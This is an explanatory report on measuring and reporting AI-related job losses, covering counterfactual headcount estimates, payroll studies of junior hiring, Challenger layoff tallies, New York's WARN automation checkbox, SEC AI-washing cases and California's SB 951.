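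The average number of DEI terms rose fivefold over the period, while the average diversity of staff rose only modestly. Companies with more diverse staff talked about diversity more, but the connection was very weak. A company whose share of women was 16 percentage points higher used, on average, less than 3.5% more DEI terms. Without controls for industry and year, staff make-up explained less than 1% of the variation in how much companies talked about DEI.

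Baker and colleagues then identified "diversity washers", companies that talked about DEI more, relative to the diversity of their staff, than other companies did. These companies used more forward-looking language but went on to hire fewer women and non-white candidates, even for junior jobs, which weakens the defence that they were describing what they hoped to become. They were also more likely to be penalised for discrimination, and their language was vaguer.

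Diversity washers nevertheless got higher ESG scores from two large rating firms, both of which rely heavily on what companies disclose voluntarily. ESG-focused funds also owned more of their shares. The legal risk was small, because US courts had dismissed nearly all lawsuits against companies for failing to live up to their DEI commitments, treating the commitments as "puffery". In Bloomberg Law's *CEOs Touting Diversity May See Big Benefits Even Without Action* (2023), Larcker said it was hard to have a real debate unless companies disclosed the actual makeup of their workforces.

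The study can't show how common diversity washing is, because its measure compares companies with one another. About half of the observations get the label, and that would still be true if every company became more honest. The measure also relies on counting words, so an admission of poor diversity counts the same as a boast. And some of the disclosure was required, because from 2009 companies had to explain whether and how they considered diversity when choosing directors.

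A more serious limitation is that Baker and colleagues compared companies within the same industry, and many of their results lose statistical significance when they instead follow each company over time. So there is good evidence that companies that talk too much differ from the rest, for instance in their discrimination penalties, but much weaker evidence that a company starts talking more when its own record gets worse.

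Researchers could use the same design for AI by comparing how companies talk about it with their headcounts in the jobs it is most likely to affect. Online profiles overrepresent office workers, which Revelio tries to correct for, but this matters less here because much of the concern is about office jobs. The comparison could reveal a company that credits AI with large staff savings when its headcount hasn't changed, or one that promises AI will only assist its claims handlers while their number halves.

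Headcount data could not show that AI caused a change in staffing, because that depends on what headcount would have been without AI. If companies' statements about diversity, which is easy to count, had so little to do with the makeup of their staff, there is little reason to expect their statements about AI to be more accurate.

### When reports are accurate or too modest

Some voluntary reports do reflect performance. *Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* cites two studies, by Hummel and Schlick (2016) and Haque and Ntim (2018), in which well-governed companies volunteered high-quality information and poorly governed ones published low-quality information. The diversity washers' vague language fits this pattern, which suggests that readers should pay more attention to a report's precision than to its length. For example, critics could check an insurer's claim that it found other jobs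 for 140 of its 200 claims handlers by June.

Companies also make mistakes and correct them. Researchers at Harvard Business School and the University of Michigan examined the emissions reports of 724 companies that had been in the S&P 500 between 2010 and 2024. The companies later revised 58% of their estimates, usually upwards, according to E&E News' *US companies routinely underestimate their emissions*. A company trying to deceive people would be unlikely to publish a worse number later. Many of the first estimates were probably too low because they were incomplete. But whatever the motive, the first figure tends to get the attention. Early counts of AI job losses are also likely to be too low, because formal layoffs are easier to count than vacancies that managers decided not to fill.

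Other companies understate their achievements. *Do companies deliberately underreport environmental progress?* (2015) notes that Lyon and Kim, who had found exaggeration in the 1605(b) registry, later wrote a paper on both exaggeration and "undue modesty", which they called brownwash. Deliberately saying little about strong environmental or social performance is now more commonly called greenhushing. According to *Greenhushing and Reputational Threat*, a World Economic Forum report found that nearly a quarter of 1,200 companies kept quiet about their science-based targets for cutting emissions.

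That manuscript also compares what 1,512 companies around the world did internally about sustainability from 2003 to 2022 with how much they communicated externally. Companies that did more also communicated more, up to a point beyond which they communicated less. Companies with strong reputations reached that point at a lower level of activity.

The explanation in the manuscript is that publicity attracts scrutiny, and even a well-run company can come out of it badly. Suppose that 80% of well-run companies pass a close inspection, against 40% of badly run ones. Communication runs on a scale from 0 to 1, and the more a company communicates, the more likely an inspection becomes and the more the publicity costs. The model then gives the best level for a well-run company:

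| Readers' initial belief that the company is well run | Best level of communication |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.03 |
| 35% | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.01 |

At 5%, readers are so doubtful that even a pass would not change their minds much, while at 90% the company has little left to gain, like the well-regarded companies in Lyon and Maxwell's model.

Greenhushing is harder to establish than exaggeration. If the most active companies' communication only levelled off, they might have run out of things to report. A fall is better evidence that they were holding back, but it doesn't show why. Some may have feared criticism, while others may have seen no point in spending money on publicity.

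Employers that treat workers well when they adopt AI have similar reasons to keep quiet. An insurer that found new jobs for most of its claims handlers might not want to publicise it, because reporters would first ask what happened to the rest. Voluntary reports could therefore leave out some of the best employers as well as some of the worst.

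## What counts as a job affected by AI

Even an honest employer has to decide which job changes to count. Suppose a bank has 1,000 call-centre staff at three sites of equal size, and introduces an AI system that answers routine calls. Over the next year it lays off 40 people at each site, does not replace 150 people who leave, hires 30 to support the AI system, and ends 60 jobs at a contractor that took overflow calls. Customers were also calling less often, and the bank estimates that this would have reduced its staff by 100 even without the AI system.

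The bank could truthfully give any of these answers:

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many people did the bank lay off? | 3 × 40 | 120 |
| How much did its staff change? | −120 − 150 + 30 | −240 |
| How much did AI change its staff? | 760 − 900 | −140 |
| How much did AI change its staff and contractors? | −140 − 60 | −200 |

The bank ends the year with 760 staff. Without AI it would have had 900, so AI reduced its staff by 140. The last answer assumes that the fall in calls would not have led the contractor to cut any jobs. The bank might not have to file any WARN notices, because 40 layoffs at a site is below the federal threshold of 50.

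### Why the counterfactual headcount is always an estimate

The −140 is the bank's actual headcount minus its counterfactual headcount, the 900 people it would have employed without the AI system. The bank can't find the 900 by keeping better records, because it can't run the same year again without the system.

The bank therefore has to estimate the counterfactual, and reasonable methods give different answers. It got 900 by assuming that if calls fell by a tenth, staff would too. It could instead use a similar bank that didn't adopt AI as a comparison. If that bank shrank by 5%, the counterfactual would be 950 and the effect −190. Or it could use its own budget from before the project. If it had budgeted for 1,050 staff, the effect would be −290.

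AI might also have caused the fall in calls. If customers stopped calling because a chatbot on the bank's website answered their questions, the bank shouldn't subtract those 100 jobs, and the effect is −240 jobs.

Even a bank that settled on −140 couldn't say which people lost their jobs to AI. It lost 270 positions, 120 through layoffs and 150 by not replacing people who left. The fall in calls would have eliminated 100 of them anyway, so AI accounts for 170, and the 30 new jobs bring the net effect to −140. If those 100 were all layoffs, AI caused only 20 layoffs, plus all 150 of the unfilled positions. If they were all unfilled positions, AI caused all 120 layoffs. A form that asks only about layoffs could therefore get any number from 20 to 120, even though the bank's total stays the same.

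Employers' representatives have noticed this difficulty. Law360's *Navigating Workplace AI When Federal, State Policies Clash* (2026) points out that layoffs often have several causes. The Business Council of New York State's *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)*, a memo against New York's reporting bill, objects that companies would struggle to separate AI from wider economic factors. This is a fair objection to asking for the 170, but not to asking for the 120, the 150, the 30 or the 60.

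### What a company can see in its own records

AI can change employment through at least seven channels, and a company's records cover some much better than others.

| Channel | What the company can usually see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs | Who left, when and from which site | How many it would have laid off without AI |
| Leavers not replaced | Departures and closed vacancies | Whether it would have refilled them without AI |
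| Hiring stopped | Approved vacancies that it cancelled | Jobs that no manager got round to proposing |
| Shorter hours | Paid hours of hourly staff | Actual hours of salaried staff |
| Contractors and suppliers | Contracts and invoices | How many people did the work |
| Jobs created | New hires and their job titles | Whether it would have hired them anyway |
| Jobs lost at competitors or customers | Almost nothing | Nearly all of it |

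Not replacing people who leave and cancelling plans to hire look similar, but only the first reduces the number of people on the payroll. If the bank had planned to open a fourth site with 50 staff and dropped the plan because of AI, nobody would have left and no position would have closed. New York's AI Labor Information Act would count unfilled positions only if they were "previously filled", according to the bill's text from the New York State Senate. The federal bill, U.S. Congress' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), requires that someone held the position during the previous quarter, so a company that left a vacancy open for a year before giving up on it would apparently not have to report it.

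Shorter hours can remove a lot of work without changing headcount. If the bank cut the hours of 80 employees from 40 a week to 30, it would remove 800 hours of work a week, the equivalent of 20 full-time jobs.

With contractors, the bank may see only a smaller bill. The bank can count the 60 jobs in the example because the contract specified them, but many suppliers charge per call or per document. The contractor may also have moved some of the 60 people to another client, so fewer than 60 may be out of work.

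Losses at other companies are the hardest to trace. If the bank's AI speeds up service and draws customers from a rival, the rival may close a call centre, and neither company would think to report those job losses as an effect of the bank's AI. Company reports can also overstate total job losses, because people the bank didn't hire may find work elsewhere. Adding up every company's AI effect would therefore not give the effect on the whole economy.

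Hiring freezes and layoffs can produce the same headcount, but they harm different people. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, note that a hiring freeze protects existing staff at the expense of outsiders, whereas layoffs hurt people who already have jobs.

### Evidence that employers are hiring fewer young workers

The best US evidence suggests that AI affects employment through hiring rather than layoffs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from ADP, a payroll company, to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much a language model could speed up their tasks, and divided them into five groups.

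Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew by about 10%. Employment in the most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). In July 2025 the gap was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%.

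The gap came from differences in hiring, not from young workers leaving their jobs faster. The rate at which they left fell after 2022, at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention a study of unemployment claims in California that found tentative signs of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

The 19% measures how far young workers' employment in exposed occupations fell behind their employment in unexposed ones, not the share of their jobs that AI destroyed. Suppose exposed and unexposed occupations each employ 1,000 young people, and 100 of them take unexposed jobs instead of exposed ones. Exposed occupations then employ 900 and unexposed ones 1,100, so exposed employment is 18% lower, although just as many people have jobs. In the ADP data, total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by only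 about 2%.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. They tested several other explanations:

- **Education.** The most exposed fifth of occupations did about 18 percentage points worse than the least exposed fifth for young workers. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts this to 9 points. The larger figure is better if AI does the kind of work people learn at college, and the smaller one if graduates had separate problems, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic.
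- **The pandemic.** Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. So 13 points of the decline merely undid the earlier boom, and 17 took exposed occupations below their old position.
- **Remote work.** Some economists blame it for the fall in junior hiring. Controlling for it reduces the gap only from 18 points to 15.
- **The choice of firms.** Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, and disagree most on education, health and public administration. Some young people may have found work at firms outside the ADP sample.

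*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) studies individual firms, which comes closer to what an employer would have to report. It combines online résumés with job advertisements from about 281,000 US firms, and counts a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so.

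Junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel until the end of 2022. Six quarters later, it had fallen about 9% at adopters relative to other firms, while senior employment showed no such break. When Hosseini and Lichtinger instead measured time from each firm's first such advertisement, junior employment was about 8% lower after eight quarters, with no significant difference beforehand.

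Relative to other firms, each adopter hired 4.0 fewer juniors a quarter, and 1.1 fewer juniors left. Adopters therefore cut junior jobs by hiring less, and the fall in departures offset about a quarter of the drop in hiring. Promotions rose slightly, which also moved a few people out of junior jobs.

Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the hiring decline as about 80%, but they divide it by an average of 5.06 junior hires, which appears to cover all firms. Adopters are much larger and hired about 30 people a quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so a decline of around 25% is more plausible. That also fits the employment figures better, since a net loss of 2.9 juniors a quarter comes to about 17 over six quarters, or 8% of the roughly 225 juniors at an average adopter.

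The study can't detect firms whose staff use AI but that didn't recruit specifically for it. Counting those firms as non-adopters probably makes the measured effect too small. The measured effect would also be too small if adopters took customers from other firms, which then cut their own junior staff. But adopters are larger and more concentrated in technology and professional services, and may have cut junior hiring for reasons unrelated to AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign that adopters had been unusually sensitive to past changes in monetary policy, which makes higher interest rates a less likely explanation.

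Another reason for caution is that young workers in exposed industries saw similar relative declines long before generative AI. Meng and Chen used official records to compare young and older workers in exposed and other industries. They found a relative decline for the young of about 16% by late 2025, but the same calculation gives declines of roughly 15% to 18% after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09. In those recessions, older workers in exposed industries lost jobs too, which doesn't seem to have happened this time. A similar comparison using household survey data gives a decline of about 12%, but only 2% with a different weighting method.

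Meng and Chen also found that how much of a job loss is attributed to hiring rather than departures depends on who counts as a hire. Some official figures include people who start and leave within the same quarter, and others include only those still on the payroll at the end of it. Two employers could easily report identical job losses differently if they don't count temporary staff the same way.

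Studies from elsewhere also differ. Meng and Chen cite Danish research that found early-career jobs did not decline more at workplaces that adopted AI than at others. They also cite a study that linked adoption of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to more hiring of junior software engineers.

Studies that find no clear effect of AI on jobs don't show that it has had none. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026), Meng and Chen note that US workers spent only 4.1% to 6.3% of their hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026, and saved about 0.36 hours for each hour of use. Even if employers used all the saved time to cut jobs, they would cut only about 2% of them, which surveys can easily miss. When Meng and Chen re-estimated a comparison by Yale's Budget Lab, they could not rule out a loss of up to 0.39 hours of work per hour of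 AI use, slightly more than the 0.36 hours saved.

### How the wording changes the number

Laws and bills on AI layoffs use different tests of causation. The AI Labor Information Act has the loosest test, "in part". It was still unsigned in September, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026). The federal bill uses "substantially due to". A different federal proposal would test whether AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*. Another bill in the New York State Senate uses "in whole or in substantial part", as California's law does. The words "in whole" don't change which layoffs count, because a layoff caused wholly by AI also meets the looser test.

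The bank can apply each test to its 270 lost positions, 90 at each of three sites. Suppose the fall in calls alone would have removed 70 positions at one site and 15 at each of the other two. AI then accounts for 20 of the 90 losses at the first site (22%) and 75 of the 90 at each of the others (83%). Suppose also that the bank defines "substantial" as at least half.

| Wording | Layoffs | Layoffs and unfilled positions |
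|---|---|---|
| In whole | 0 | 0 |
| In substantial part, judged site by site | 80 | 180 |
| In substantial part, judged for the whole bank | 120 | 270 |
| In part | 120 | 270 |

Falling calls and AI both played some part in the losses at every site, so the bank would count zero positions lost "in whole" to AI and 270 lost "in part" to it. Under a threshold of half, all 270 count if the bank is judged as a whole, because AI accounts for 63% of its losses. If each site is judged separately, the first site drops out, though a 20% threshold would include it.

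None of these tests gives 170, the number of positions AI removed in the example. Each test counts a position fully or not at all, whereas AI's effect is the difference between the total number of positions with AI and the total without it. The "in part" wording therefore includes 100 positions that would have gone anyway, and the "in whole" wording leaves out all 170 that AI removed.

The federal bill doesn't define "substantially", so each employer would have to choose a threshold and decide whether to apply it to a person, a site or the whole company. Ten banks identical to this one could report a total of anywhere from 0 to 2,700. Kevin Frazier, the Texas law fellow, warned in the National Law Review that without a standard method, adding up such reports could lead lawmakers to "draw faulty conclusions".

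According to the text from the New York State Senate, a New York bill on layoff notices would ask employers for the estimated percentage of positions affected, if they know it. That would give more detail than a checkbox, but a position can be affected by AI and still disappear mainly for another reason. The bank could reasonably report 100 percent.

Workers' answers also depend on how the question is worded. The National Law Review reports that only 1% of laid-off workers in a June 2026 Gallup poll named AI as the primary reason for their layoff. Gallup noted that this could understate AI's indirect effects, because AI can make a wider restructuring possible without anyone calling it an AI layoff. The figure would probably have been higher if the poll had asked whether AI played any part.

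### Why expected savings are not measured effects

Employers also forecast how many jobs AI will remove. If the bank tells investors in January that AI will remove 300 positions by December, the forecast is not evidence that 300 jobs have gone. At the end of the year, the bank can compare it with the estimated effect of −140.

Time saved by AI eliminates jobs only if the company employs fewer people as a result. If AI saves the bank's 1,000 staff 2% of their time, that equals the work of 20 people, but the bank might keep all its staff and use the time to answer calls faster.

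Forecasts can also be wrong about how firms will cut jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite an April 2024 survey in which 78% of 804 US hiring managers expected to lay off recent graduates because of AI. In their own data, which run to March 2025, junior departures at firms that adopted AI fell relative to other firms. The survey and the study cover different employers, but the survey would have been a poor guide to how adopters cut junior jobs.

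Expectations about AI can nevertheless reduce employment before AI does any of the work. Junior employment at firms that adopted AI began to fall in early 2023, only months after ChatGPT came out, which is unusually fast for automation. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they thought AI would soon do, because not hiring someone is cheaper than laying them off later. They couldn't test this directly, and they note that the decline may prove temporary if firms overestimated what AI could do.

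An employer should report separately, with dates, the jobs it cuts or leaves unfilled because managers expect AI to do the work. Suppose a bank leaves 20 vacancies unfilled in March because an AI system is due in October. If the system doesn't work, the bank will probably have to fill them.

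## What employers say about AI layoffs in public and in legal notices

Employers' public announcements mix jobs that AI has already replaced with jobs that managers expect it to replace. Challenger, Gray & Christmas builds the best-known US count of AI layoffs from these announcements. It counted 142,393 AI layoffs from January to November 2026, or 21% of all announced cuts, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025, according to Giella. Employers reported no AI layoffs in the notices they sent New York State during the first year that the state asked about automation.

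### How Challenger counts AI layoffs

Challenger sorts announced job cuts by the reason the employer gives, such as a closure, weak demand or AI, and takes the employer's word for it. AI has had its own category since 2023, and employers have attributed 214,218 cuts to it since then, according to the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). Two-thirds of those cuts were announced in 2026.

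Someone still has to decide whether an employer's statement attributes layoffs to AI. Fortune reported that when the chief executive of UPS linked layoffs to new technology, her example was salespeople who could now write proposals without asking pricing experts. A spokesperson later said that executives had made no explicit connection between AI and the layoffs on the earnings call. Depending on how strictly someone reads these statements, they could count all of these layoffs as AI layoffs or none of them.

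The count of AI layoffs also depends on how cuts are categorized. Challenger has a separate category for "technological update", which can include automation. In its report for September 2025, it attributed 17,375 of that year's cuts to AI and 20,219 to technological updates, so merging the two would have more than doubled the AI count.

Lee's *AI Layoffs Tracker* uses a broader rule for technology companies. It counts layoffs that the company or the press attributes to AI, whether the company wanted to replace people, pay for AI investment or respond to disruption AI caused in its market. A software firm that lost its customers to a chatbot could therefore have AI layoffs without using AI itself.

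Challenger records a cut when the employer announces it, which can be years before anyone leaves. According to Blumenfeld, Procter & Gamble said in November that it plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. A company that announces 15,000 cuts over four years adds all 15,000 to a single month's total, although it may cut fewer than 4,000 jobs a year.

Large plans like this make the monthly figures volatile. Employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November, more than 16 times as many as in October, CFi.CN reports. That was 28% of November's cuts, compared with at most 3% of October's. AI's actual effect on employment can hardly have grown sixteenfold in a month. More employers outside technology also linked their cuts to automation, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). Andy Challenger, an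 executive at the firm, told Newsweek that consumer products makers and insurers were tying AI to "long-term plans for how the work gets done".

AI's share of all announced job cuts rose from 5% in the first eleven months of 2025 to 21% a year later. Part of the rise came from a 92% fall in government cuts, from roughly 300,000 to 23,794, which shrank the total. Excluding government, the share still rose from about 6% to 21%, so employers started naming AI much more often.

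It is harder to tell whether AI also began causing many more job cuts. Cuts that employers explained in other ways fell by about half, from about 1.12 million to 550,000. The Challenger totals are consistent with AI causing more layoffs while other causes faded, but also with employers blaming AI for layoffs they would once have blamed on the economy.

### How large the gap with New York is

According to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*, 162 employers sent New York more than 750 layoff notices covering almost 28,300 workers over nearly a year. None of the notices listed AI. Giella's December 2026 article gives no later count.

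If those 28,300 workers had lost their jobs to AI at the 2025 rates of 5% to 6%, the notices would have missed 1,400 to 1,700 AI layoffs. At the 2026 rate of 21%, they would have missed about 5,900, but most of the checkbox's first year fell in 2025.

A handful of large employers could account for that many people. Suppose that one in every hundred employers filing a notice had made layoffs it recognised as due to AI, and that all of them answered honestly. The chance of seeing no ticked box among 162 employers would then be:

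0.99¹⁶² ≈ 0.20

If each of the 162 employers that filed had a 3% chance of having made AI layoffs, and all of them reported honestly, the chance that none would report any is 0.97¹⁶², or less than 1%. So the empty first-year record fits honest reporting only if AI layoffs were rare among those employers.

Notices from after the first year would be a harder test of whether rarity explains the empty boxes. AI was the leading reason in Challenger's count for three months in a row up to May 2026 (Revell, 2026, *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month*). If New York employers left the box empty throughout those months too, rarity would be a much weaker explanation.

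### AI layoffs that New York's form would miss

Some of the layoffs in Challenger's count happened outside New York. California employers announced 20% of this year's cuts, while New York's share in November was 7%. These state figures are uncertain because Challenger has probably assigned some cuts to the head office's state rather than the state where people will lose their jobs. Ohio, for example, led all states in November with 15,790 cuts. Procter & Gamble has its headquarters there but makes its products in many places.

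New York's thresholds exclude other layoffs. Gutstein and Uddin explain that a mass layoff requires a notice if, within 30 days, it affects at least 250 full-time employees, or at least 25 who make up a third of the site's staff. An insurer with 900 people in one office could lay off 240 of them without filing, because 240 is below 250 and only 27% of the staff. The form also doesn't cover vacancies that employers leave unfilled, though the payroll evidence suggests AI has had most of its effect there so far.

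However, geography and thresholds can't explain why employers left the automation box unchecked on the notices they did file. Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley have all discussed adopting AI tools but filed notices without selecting automation, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026).

### Why an employer might leave the box empty

An employer that uses AI may still lay people off for other reasons, so some of these employers may have answered correctly. The National Law Review reports that the notices cited reasons such as economic circumstances, the end of a contract, bankruptcy, the sale of the business or relocation. Most of these are plausible, since a company that loses its main contract, for example, has a reason to lay people off whether or not it uses AI.

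The question's vague wording makes an empty box even harder to interpret, and descriptions of the form differ. The National Law Review says it asks whether technology contributed to the layoffs, while Government Technology describes AI as one of several reasons that employers choose from. A company with both falling sales and a new AI system should tick the box if any contribution counts, but if it has to pick one main reason, it would probably pick falling sales.

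Employers can also give an uninformative reason. Money Tracker Daily's *Weil, Gotshal & Manges Layoffs in New York* (2026), a copy of state records, lists a notice from 30 November 2026 that covers 731 workers at the law firm and gives the reason as "Other". The record contains nothing that connects the notice with AI or rules AI out.

Employers that tick the box must then name the technology responsible, which could upset staff or interest competitors. They face no follow-up if they leave it empty. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Newsweek that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts and whether answering is mandatory.

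Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) warned before the box existed that employers might be reluctant to admit AI's role. That is plausible, but proving it would take something like an internal memo attributing a layoff to AI when the employer had blamed the economy in its notice. Public reluctance is easier to find. According to Tech.co's *These Companies Have Already Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026*, the software company HubSpot told its employees that about 660 layoffs were "not driven by AI-related efficiencies", but also that its new focus on AI meant it had to move faster. Another software company, monday.com, cut about 620 jobs and also denied that it was directly replacing employees with AI.

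Both denials could be true. A company can lay off marketing staff to hire AI engineers without automating their work. Lee's tracker could count those layoffs because it includes cuts that fund AI investment, but an employer could reasonably think that New York's question about automation doesn't cover them.

Amazon's statements support several of these explanations. In June 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff he expected efficiency gains from AI to reduce the corporate workforce over the next few years. In October, in a memo announcing about 14,000 corporate job cuts, the company called AI the most transformative technology since the internet. Two days later, Jassy told investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least", and attributed them to culture, meaning too many layers of management.

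Amazon's New York filings are consistent with Jassy's remarks on the October call, but anyone who relied on his June memo would suspect the company of hiding AI layoffs from the state. His remarks don't strictly contradict each other, because a company can expect AI to remove jobs later and cut jobs now for another reason. But the sequence made it easy to read the October cuts as the start of what he had predicted in June.

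### When companies credit AI too early

Employers can also exaggerate AI's effect on jobs in their public statements. Commonwealth Bank of Australia said in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new AI voice system had reduced the number of calls. The union said that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime to handle them, and it took the case to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed the cuts and admitted that it had not considered everything relevant when it decided it no longer needed the jobs.

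The union could challenge the bank because its members answered the phones and knew how busy the lines were, which investors reading the original announcement did not know. Without the union, few outsiders would have found out that the bank was wrong.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, reversed its plans more gradually. It said in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive said that too much attention to cost had lowered service quality, and the company started recruiting human agents again. The 2024 figure may have accurately reflected how many conversations the assistant handled, but it was a poor predictor of how many people the company would need.

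A tally of announced layoffs does not normally go down when a company later rehires. It would have included the Australian bank's 45 job cuts in July but not their reversal in August. To find out how many jobs AI has removed, readers would have to follow each announcement for a year or two.

### What executives say in confidence

Companies have less reason to exaggerate in confidential surveys. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% of firms reported that AI had had no effect on their employment or productivity over the previous three years. Similarly, very few businesses reported AI layoffs in the New York Fed's August 2025 survey.

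The same executives expected AI to cut employment by an average of 0.7% over the next three years. The United States has roughly 135 million private-sector jobs, so a 0.7% cut there would be about 945,000 jobs, or 315,000 a year, more than twice Challenger's count for the first eleven months of 2026. Challenger's figure could therefore overstate the layoffs AI has caused so far and still be small next to the cuts executives expect, especially if employers make most of them by not replacing people who leave.

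Companies can announce AI layoffs before AI has had much effect because some cut jobs based on what they expect it to do. *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential—Not Its Performance* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) reports a second survey, of 1,006 executives in December 2025. About 60% said their organisations had already reduced headcount in anticipation of AI, and a third of those described the reductions as large. Only 2% said their organisations had made large reductions because of AI they had put in place.

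The 60% may be compatible with the 80% of firms that reported no effect, because the questions differed. An executive who cuts jobs in anticipation of AI might not regard that as an effect of AI. Yotzov and colleagues also drew samples meant to represent firms of different sizes and industries, so their results are the better guide to how common AI's effects are. Executives can be wrong even when they have no reason to mislead, and few will have estimated how many people they would have employed without AI.

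The surveys and the reversals suggest that many of the cuts in Challenger's count reflect plans and expectations for AI. New York's form covers specific people who are about to leave, so employers filling it in have less reason to mention a system that doesn't work yet. The two records would then differ even if no employer lied. But surveys can't rule out that particular employers are concealing AI's role, and the form's vague question gives those employers an easy excuse.

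### What US securities law has punished

Regulators have pursued AI washing mainly over claims about what a company's product could do. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled its first such cases with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a combined $400,000 for making false claims about using AI.

Two later cases were more closely related to jobs, because they concerned whether AI or people were doing the work. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about its voice system for drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for people to take orders, but people had to step in on the vast majority of orders. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They alleged that he had told investors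 AI was completing purchases when contractors were completing them by hand.

Investigators in these cases could compare the claim with a record of who had done the work. They could check a bank's claim that its chatbot now answered 80% of calls in the same way. A bank's claim that AI was the reason for 500 layoffs would be much harder to check, because there is no record of how many people the bank would have kept without AI.

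Forecasts carry even less risk, because US law protects many forward-looking statements from private lawsuits if the company adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. A company that wants credit from investors is therefore safer predicting that AI will remove 5,000 jobs by 2030 than claiming that AI removed 500 last year. Counts of AI layoffs can include either kind of announcement.

### Five rules and proposals

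Lawmakers have responded to the poor information with more reporting duties. The position in early December 2026 was as follows:

| Rule | Status | When an employer must report | Jobs left unfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's checkbox | In use since March 2025 | When it files a WARN notice | Not covered |
| California's SB 951 | Signed on 30 September 2026 | When a mass layoff, relocation or closure is due to AI | State study only |
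| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | In effect since October 2026 | When it files a WARN notice | Not covered by the notice |
| New York's S8706-B, the AI Labor Information Act | Passed in June 2026, with no signature reported | Every year | Covered if someone held the job before |
| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Pending in Congress | Every quarter | Covered if someone held the job in the previous quarter |

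### California's SB 951

California's law adds AI to the notice that employers must already give 60 days before a mass layoff, relocation or closure. If an AI system or other automated technology caused it "in whole or in substantial part" by replacing or automating positions, the notice must give:

- the number, occupations and locations of the layoffs substantially due to the technology
- the job functions it will automate
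- the type of system

The employer must also print "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top, according to the enacted text on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy.

This is far more informative than a checkbox, and the state must publish summaries of the notices and quarterly totals. But Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* points out that the law does not change the thresholds, notice period or penalties. The law applies only to sites that have employed at least 75 people in the past year, and it defines a mass layoff as the loss of at least 50 jobs at a site within 30 days. Laying off 45 people in January and 45 more in March would not meet that definition, and neither would cuts spread thinly over many sites, as at the hypothetical bank.

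The phrase "replacing or automating employment positions" narrows the duty further. It covers a call centre where AI takes over the calls, but doesn't obviously cover a company that lays people off to pay for data centres, or one that has lost its customers to an AI product.

Layoffs only partly caused by AI are another problem, because the law sets no percentage for a "substantial" cause. If AI accounts for 30 of 100 layoffs and the employer considers that insubstantial, it would file an ordinary notice, and the 30 jobs would be missing from the state's total of AI-related layoffs.

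SB 951 creates no separate penalty for omitting the AI details or getting them wrong. Employers that fail to give notice already face a civil penalty of up to $500 a day. That penalty could apply if a court decided that a notice without the required details isn't valid, but someone would first have to prove that AI was a substantial cause.

Earlier versions of the bill required much more of employers. According to the CalMatters record, one version required 90 days' notice before technology displaced 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was fewer. Affected workers would also have had the first chance to bid for other jobs at the company. Several versions required a separate notice when an employer permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI, and a later one set a penalty of up to $500 a day for failing to send it.

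One version of the bill required that hiring notice when hiring ended "directly and primarily due to" AI, and a later version required it only when hiring ended wholly because of AI. Few employers would have had to give notice under the later version, since they could nearly always point to another contributing cause. The legislature eventually dropped the duty and ordered a study instead.

The study must reach the legislature by 1 January 2028, and the section requiring it expires a year later. It uses a broader definition of stopped hiring, covering cases that AI caused "in whole or in part". But the state employment department only has to include at least one of four items, such as recommendations for a future notice requirement or a summary of existing research, so it could comply without collecting anything new from employers.

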